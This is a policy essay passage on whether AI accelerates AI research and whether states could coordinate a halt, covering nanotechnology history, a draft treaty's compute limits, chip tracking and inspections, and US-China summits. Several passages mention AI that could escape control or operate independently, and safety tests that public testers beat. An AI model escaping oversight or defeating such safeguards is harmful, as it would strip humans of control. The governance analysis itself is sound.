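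Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026). Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Broad capability indexes do not show the sharp break that appears in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesised on 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

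The evidence therefore supports some catalysis, probably between a small gain and a tripling of speed at one leading company. How much an abstainer loses depends on whether the gain keeps growing. After ten years, a developer working at a constant 1.1 times the old pace is one year ahead, and one working at twice the old pace is ten years ahead. These leads compound only if each generation of AI raises the speed again.

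Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate research sooner than he had believed, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. A doubling of speed rules out the view that a chip shortage already holds research back severely. The shortage could still matter later, because even a brilliant researcher needs chips to run experiments.

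### Why nobody has built an assembler

Eric Drexler published the technical idea behind molecular nanotechnology in 1981 and made it famous with his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. The assembler he proposed would be about the size of a bacterium. Its arm would pick up a reactive molecule, press it into place until it bonded, and repeat this according to a program. Drexler calculated that the arm could move about 50 million times as fast as a human arm because it would be about 50 million times shorter. He cited living cells as proof that molecular machines can work. The physicist Richard Feynman had argued in 1959 that no law of physics prevents people from building things atom by atom.

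Self-replication was central to the plan because atoms are so small. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^22 of them. One assembler placing a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond. If assemblers could copy themselves, 44 doublings would turn one into nearly 18 trillion, which together could build the gram in under an hour.

Reynolds recounts that Drexler at first kept quiet about his idea for nanotechnology because it might lead to great dangers. Drexler changed his mind when he realised that other people could think of it too, and he later learned that Feynman had anticipated the basic principles. He then decided that the responsible course was to guide the technology's development, since he could not prevent it.

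The chemist Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought there was nothing to guide because assemblers were impossible. He gave two reasons in *Scientific American* in 2001. To control a chemical reaction, a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction, and there would not be enough room for that many "fingers". The fingers would also be sticky, because their own atoms would bond to the atoms they were carrying.

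Drexler replied that an assembler would not need fingers because it would hold a whole reactive molecule and bring it to the right place, much as enzymes and ribosomes do in cells. In an exchange of letters that *Chemical & Engineering News* published in 2003, Smalley answered that enzymes work in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would use a different kind of chemistry that needed no liquid. Smalley had aimed his finger argument at a machine Drexler had not proposed. But he was right to doubt that the new chemistry would work for a wide range of products, and no experiment had settled the question by the time he died in 2005.

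President Clinton announced the US National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and federal agencies have since spent more than $40 billion under it. Most of the money has gone to new materials, electronics and medicine rather than to Drexler's idea, because the initiative defines nanotechnology roughly by size, as work on structures between 1 and 100 nanometres across. Reynolds noticed in 2003 that researchers seeking funding were already using the word very broadly. That year Congress ordered a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible, although an earlier version of the bill had asked about molecular manufacturing, which is closer to what Drexler proposed. A National Research Council committee reported in 2006 that nobody could reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve. It recommended experiments to test the theory, but only a few small projects followed.

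Scientists have since made several of the parts an assembler might need. They can fold DNA into chosen shapes and use scanning microscopes to place single atoms on a surface. In 2013 a team in Manchester built a molecular machine that joins amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a ribosome. Protein design, the route Drexler suggested in 1981, has advanced the most. The biochemist David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry for it, and AI has made it much faster. None of these devices can build a wide range of products, and none can copy itself.

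Deliberate restraint explains little of this. No government banned the research. ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, called for a moratorium on all nanotechnology, but spending kept rising. The Foresight Institute's guidelines ruled out only machines that could copy themselves outdoors. Fear may have had an indirect effect, since scientists seeking money for new materials had good reason to avoid talking about gray goo.

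Neglect is a better but incomplete explanation. American agencies decided not to spend much on assemblers, but Japan also had a large nanotechnology programme, and any rich country or company could have tried to build them. If assemblers had looked feasible and enormously valuable, somebody would probably have made a serious attempt in 40 years.

Technical difficulty probably caused much of the neglect of assemblers. An assembler, a machine that places atoms one at a time, has almost no commercial use until it can copy itself, so investors would have had to fund decades of work without any sales. Better coatings and smaller transistors, by contrast, earned money immediately. Because the early steps towards an assembler did not fund the later ones, its expected advantage attracted very little development.

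Molecular nanotechnology is weak evidence that the world can relinquish a technology, because nobody had to resist one that worked. It is also evidence that rivals do not always rush to build whatever promises them the largest advantage. Governments knew about a technology that might have transformed manufacturing and war, and most did little to develop it. They may reconsider if AI makes the chemistry easier.

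### When catalysis is a reason to stop

A technology that speeds up invention also speeds up dangerous inventions. AI that can do biology may bring forward both new vaccines and new plagues, and the plagues would spread beyond the country that had the AI. If the technology could also escape control, everyone would be in danger, including its builder. States would then have a stronger shared interest in stopping, and might face an assurance game, in which each prefers to stop if the others do, instead of a race.

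Catalysis raises both the prize and the danger, so it makes restraint more attractive only if governments think the danger has grown enough to make up for the larger prize. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 4 to a state, building alone is worth 5 and ruin is worth −20. A state that trusts its rival to refrain will also refrain if building carries a chance of ruin above 4%. If catalysis doubles the prize for building alone to 10, that chance has to be above 20%.

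Catalysis also makes early restraint more valuable than late restraint. In the example of the two economies, the adopter is 3% ahead after one year and 81% ahead after 20. A halt after one year would preserve a gap that hardly matters. A halt after 20 years would require either the country behind to accept a large and lasting disadvantage or the leader to give up some of its advantage.

Restraint is also harder to enforce if it starts late. If AI has doubled the speed of research, six months of undetected cheating achieve what used to take a year. At ten times the speed, they achieve what used to take five years. A secret project would have fewer chips and so would progress more slowly than this, but inspectors would still have much less time to find it.

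Acting early is hard because people have less reason to believe in the danger, and Amodei argues that researchers could have learned little about it from the weaker models of 2023. The early period for AI may already be ending. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

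Some of the people who benefit most from a technology that speeds up others now want to limit it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's loss figures, although they help competitors, because he thought shared safety measures were urgent. He has proposed that companies agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's own loss curve. He wrote that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", meaning AI that builds its own successors unsupervised, but he saw drawbacks in using loss as the limit. Lorica reports Anthropic's warning that companies under such a limit would try to get more out of reinforcement learning, or use the waiting time to find better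 ways to train. Reynolds had described much the same problem with banning assemblers.

A limit on using AI to improve AI would still let people use existing systems for medicine or engineering, so they would lose much less than if they gave up AI altogether. But someone would have to determine how much of a company's research AI was doing. METR spent 11 weeks on this at Anthropic, with the company's cooperation, and could still only tentatively estimate how much of the faster progress was due to AI.

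## Whether states could coordinate a halt to AI

Critics say that halting AI would take worldwide coordination that nobody has the power to bring about. This claim combines four questions: how many governments would have to agree, what they would have to stop, whether they could detect cheating, and who would stop the cheaters. Governments are much closer to a workable answer on some of these than on others.

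In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) address all four in a draft treaty of fifteen articles. They write as advocates, since they work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and where Soares is president. Their treaty would turn the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence into rules. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist, but think it would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if states adopted it now.

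### Who would have to agree

A country that stopped alone would gain little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. If both countries stopped but did nothing to restrain others, another developer would probably reach the present frontier within a couple of years.

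A halt would therefore eventually have to cover every country, but it could start with the United States and China. The draft treaty gives control to an Executive Council with these two countries as its first members, and neither could be outvoted. Other governments would join partly because only members could buy AI chips.

That threat is credible because so few companies can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for making the most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory the chips need. China is building its own supply chain, but it would be inside the agreement. Including Taiwan would be more awkward, because China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement for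 nuclear material. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it admits international inspectors under a three-way agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The critics are therefore right that a halt has to be global, but it would not require persuading nearly 200 governments separately. Two governments and a handful of suppliers could keep most of the others from training a leading model. It is harder to say whether those two governments would agree.

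### What would have to stop

Training an AI model means adjusting it through an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and models trained with more operations are usually more capable. The treaty sets its limits by the number of operations used in training.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may do it without permission |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list |
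| More than 10^24 | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23, on a model that existed before the treaty | Forbidden |

People could go on using existing models, but the limit for new ones is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a cautious number because setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

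Like Aguirre's cap, a limit on computation would weaken as methods improved. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, alone cut the computation needed for a given result to about a seventh. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training over many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish anything the treaty's technical body prohibited. Work on a particular application, such as drug discovery, would still be allowed if it did not advance general abilities.

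Restricting AI research is close to what Joy meant by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, and it has the weakness Hughes pointed out. A better way to train a chemistry model may also be a better way to train any other model. Scher and colleagues say research restrictions are normally a bad idea and hope to keep these narrow, though they expect them to be fairly broad within AI. Officials would have to revise the restrictions as the field changed, which would give them a great deal of discretion over what scientists may study.

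### How governments would detect a breach

The treaty tries to make cheating visible by controlling the chips.

1. **Gather the existing chips.** Within 120 days, members would move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into declared data centres. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves here as a unit of measurement, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely.
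2. **Follow the new ones.** Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Factories that they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.
3. **Check what the chips are doing.** Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the work that operators had declared. Training needs much faster connections between chips than inference, which means running a finished model. Slow cables could therefore allow inference while preventing training.
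4. **Keep track of the researchers.** The leading companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

The 16-chip limit is based on how long a training run would take. At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Larger hidden clusters would be faster but easier to find. The first three columns below follow Scher and colleagues, and the last applies the same speeds to a run 100 times larger than the training limit.

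| H100s in the cluster | How easily governments could find it | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easily | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably easily | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps with difficulty | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | With difficulty | 2 years | 200 years |

A cluster that intelligence services might miss could break the limit in under two weeks. This would probably not be catastrophic, since Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they considered dangerous with 2025 methods. A much bigger training run would take a hidden cluster years, or require one large enough to see from a satellite. Chips that have already left the official records are a greater worry. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

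Under the draft, a member that suspected another could request an inspection, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the inspectors learn. It would still provide far more verification than the Biological Weapons Convention does. Rivals have accepted intrusive checks before. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles leaving certain factories.

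### Who would enforce it

Members would begin by refusing to sell chips and chip-making equipment to a country outside the agreement. If it still seemed to be building superintelligence, they could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Other members would promise not to treat such an attack as aggression. The attacker would have to announce its conditions for ending the operation, and could not annex territory. Precedents include Stuxnet, a computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

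None of this would work against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war. Each would keep the agreement only while it preferred mutual restraint to a race, as in the assurance game. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country installs switches in the other's data centres that can shut them down permanently. They left it out of the draft to keep deterrence to a minimum.

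A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or destroy its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, so a determined country might not be deterred. The world has lived with North Korea's bombs, but Scher and colleagues don't think it could survive even one uncontrolled superintelligence.

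States might also hold each other back without any agreement. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe countries threatening to sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead. This would work only if each side could see what the other was building and could damage it, and Barnett and Scher think the risk of war would be high. They would rather have governments build an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technology needed for a halt, before deciding whether to use it.

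### How governments could lose the option

A halt may become harder to arrange the longer states wait to decide. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and classes only four as reversible.

| Area | What could go wrong | Could governments reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Existing chips spread out of sight, or many more factories learn to make them | With difficulty |
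| Chips | Owners learn to fool the monitoring | Yes |
| Training limits | Better algorithms or wholly new methods need far less computation | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Developers train across many small clusters, or research restrictions fail | With difficulty |
| Dangerous models | Somebody trains or releases one, or one begins to operate independently | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI, or power spreads to more countries | With difficulty |
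| Politics | Companies gain influence, states refuse inspections, or leaders won't enforce the rules | Yes |

Any limit on computation will eventually stop working as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose the limit is 10^24 operations and a dangerous model takes 10^26 today. Developers could train that model within the limit after a little over four years at the slower rate, or about 13 months at the faster one. Lowering the limit tenfold would add only about two years at the slower rate. But if the treaty's restrictions on research, its most controversial part, cut the yearly gain to 1.3-fold, the original limit would last more than 17 years.

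Coordinating a halt would be even harder once a dangerous model existed. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. The best open models, whose developers publish their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. Even a government that deleted every copy of a dangerous model could not prove to its rivals that it had done so. To enforce a halt, states would then have to control inference (running a trained model), possibly on very small clusters.

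Barnett does not say when the window will close, because nobody knows how much spread is too much or how to recognise the last safe model in advance. But it may already have partly closed. The models Barnett warns about include any that substantially help to develop a more dangerous successor. Scher and colleagues could allow existing models to keep running because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously do enough useful research to matter. By October 2026, METR tentatively attributed to AI most of a doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress. If that is even roughly right, governments that halted training now would also have to stop today's models from doing forbidden research.

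Barnett recommends measures that would keep a later halt possible without much sacrifice today. Governments could find out where the chips are and require new ones to report their location. They could encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, keep chip-making in a few countries, and fund research on monitoring. These precautions make sense even for a government that doubts it will ever want a halt.

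### When a halt would end

A treaty that halts AI development also needs terms for resuming it, or the moratorium may turn into relinquishment. Finke examined eight treaty regimes, including those on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the ozone layer. None specified an achievement that would end it. They mostly specified how a dissatisfied member could leave.

Finke judges conditions for ending a halt by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily everyone can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. The simple ones tend to be inaccurate. A fixed date is easy to verify, but developers can spend the last year preparing to race. A period without AI accidents may show only that the banned systems were absent, and someone who wanted to prolong the halt could deliberately cause an accident.

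Safety tests are more relevant but hard to trust. In one case Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none completed all ten tasks. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people completed all ten within five days.

Finke proposes that governments limit AI training for five years while a new organisation works out what would make it safe to raise the limit, because nobody can yet write a good condition for doing so. If governments couldn't agree on the organisation's proposals, they could extend the halt by two years or let it end. Members could leave with four months' notice, so that they could respond if an outsider caught up. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a large data centre has taken so far.

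Finke's halt would lapse if governments could not agree to continue it, even if AI was still dangerous. The treaty by Scher and colleagues has no end date, and both the United States and China would have to agree to loosen it, so either could keep the ban in force long after scientists thought it unnecessary. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting the ban, such as years of success in alignment research, but the draft contains no binding test. Finke's halt would be easier to sign, but the treaty would give more protection if alignment took decades.

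### Why governments tend to act weakly or late

*A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) extends the Collingridge dilemma to relations between states. When a technology is new, states disagree about its risks, and the few that have it gain most of the benefit while others bear much of the harm, so they agree only on vague declarations. By the time they could agree on more, the technology is entrenched, and they make the earlier declarations binding without changing them much.

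After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments quickly agreed on two treaties, one about notifying neighbours of a nuclear accident and one about helping afterwards, but neither dealt with preventing accidents. A convention on nuclear safety followed in 1994, but it largely turned existing voluntary standards into law. Synthetic biology is still at the earlier stage of guidelines and non-binding decisions.

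Rabitz expects a halt to AI to be difficult to coordinate because the risks are uncertain and a few countries do most of the research. This concentration may matter less for superintelligence, since a country that lost control of it would be among the victims. If American and Chinese leaders believed that, concentration would help, because few governments would have to agree. The theory also suggests that governments can get around unequal gains by trading concessions on unrelated subjects.

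### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have begun to discuss superintelligence, but not halting its development. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026), but they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Analysts interviewed by ABC News saw a shared risk but expected competition to continue (*Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

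The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that they remained far apart. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi wanted the two countries to address its security risks together and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

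The clearest promise concerned weapons. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next day that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). The promise would govern how AI is used but would not limit its development.

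Scher and colleagues outlined six stages leading to their treaty, starting with joint declarations, then secure channels between officials and advance notice of large training runs. The summits have produced parts of the first two stages. The third stage includes limits on training, which neither government has publicly proposed, and tests of the methods for checking chips.

The Shenzhen talks also covered about $60 billion of tariff reductions, so the United States and China have other concessions to trade. But just before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Such controls keep chips in fewer places, which would help with a later halt. They also give China a reason to build an independent supply chain, which would make a halt harder to enforce.

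Britain has proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The list does not include a cap on training. The compact could still make a halt easier to arrange if the independent checks gave inspectors access to laboratories, but Rabitz's theory predicts that an early agreement among so many countries would be mostly declarations.

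### Distillation and open models as a test of containment

The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, shows how hard it is to contain what AI companies have already built. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official called it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one reason among several.

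Companies find distillation hard to prevent because they sell their models' answers, which are what a rival needs to do it. Restricting sales to China is not enough if somebody can buy access through another country. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no one can deny customers access to it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using open models already in circulation, and would only try to prevent large amounts of further training.

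Distillation makes it harder to let one country have advanced AI while keeping it from the rest. It is less of a problem for a general halt, because it mostly helps followers catch up with a leader, and they would gain less from copying if the leader stopped. The halt would have to come before anyone trained a model that was too dangerous to share, since a later one would face the problems of non-proliferation as well as those of a ban.

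### The sceptics' reply

Hidden chips and better algorithms are more dangerous together than alone. If efficiency improved threefold each year, 1,000 hidden chips could do after four years what 81,000 do now. Inspectors would have to search for smaller and smaller clusters, eventually even in homes. A state might also run its secret project inside a military base closed to foreign inspectors.

Proponents answer that a project needs more than computation. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers in secret, because there are so few of them and other countries would notice them disappear. Restrictions on publishing would deprive the project of ideas from abroad, and any member of its staff might report it. This is a good answer while people do most of the research, but it becomes weaker as AI takes over, since a secret project would then need few researchers who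 could be missed or report it.

Sceptics can also object to the power of whoever enforces the halt. The United States and China, the two governments on the Executive Council, would decide which large models anyone could train, and each could veto inspections of itself. Any member could use force first and face the Council's review afterwards, but either of these two governments could veto a finding against itself. Smaller countries would have to trust two rivals that have reasons to keep the best permitted AI for themselves. Even if nobody has to wear the collar Bostrom describes, More's warning about a "frightening dystopia" applies here.

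Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse a system that centralises chips and tracks scientists, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give between one and ten people control of the most powerful technology in history. This argument is strongest for readers who think superintelligence will probably be controllable. People who expect it to escape control, as Scher and colleagues do, have a simpler reason to accept the risk of abuse, because a bad government can eventually fall but extinction is permanent. Neither argument justifies giving two governments this power without a check, and the draft could give other members more say over inspections and the use of force.

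Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle is that people don't understand the danger. In *Can a technology really be stopped?* they point out that governments already forbid private companies to enrich uranium without oversight, however useful the energy would be. They accept that people fear nuclear power because of the bomb, whereas most people associate AI with a helpful chatbot. On this view, states can already stop AI and need only a reason to do so. This is nearly right for the large projects that lead the field today, but too simple for small groups that might breach a halt.

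### Which parts of the capacity exist

Governments can already find the largest data centres, control most of the supply of advanced chips and shut down companies within their own borders. They can also verify a crude halt, since inspectors can confirm that a data centre has no power without new technology. Governments lack a reliable way to let chips run useful AI while proving that nobody is training a forbidden model. Better monitoring would therefore do less to make a halt possible than to reduce the amount of useful AI lost in one.

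States could probably build much of what they still lack to monitor a halt. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop chips with monitoring that could resist tampering by a capable state, and hope that engineers could refit existing chips in one or two years. An inspectorate and a register of chips would need money and staff but no scientific breakthrough. Nobody yet knows how to verify that a government has deleted a model, or how to find a small group working on a method that needs few chips. A halt would have to start before those problems became serious enough to defeat it.

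Everything else depends on political will, above all on whether the United States and China are willing to admit each other's inspectors and accept a limit on their own companies. No outside power can create that willingness. But the two governments could do most of the coordinating if both feared superintelligence more than they feared each other, so the claim that halting AI needs a coordinator nobody has is too strong. They may not have the will and the tools at the same time. If an intelligence explosion comes in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, then without the right tools they would have to switch off far more than they wanted to.
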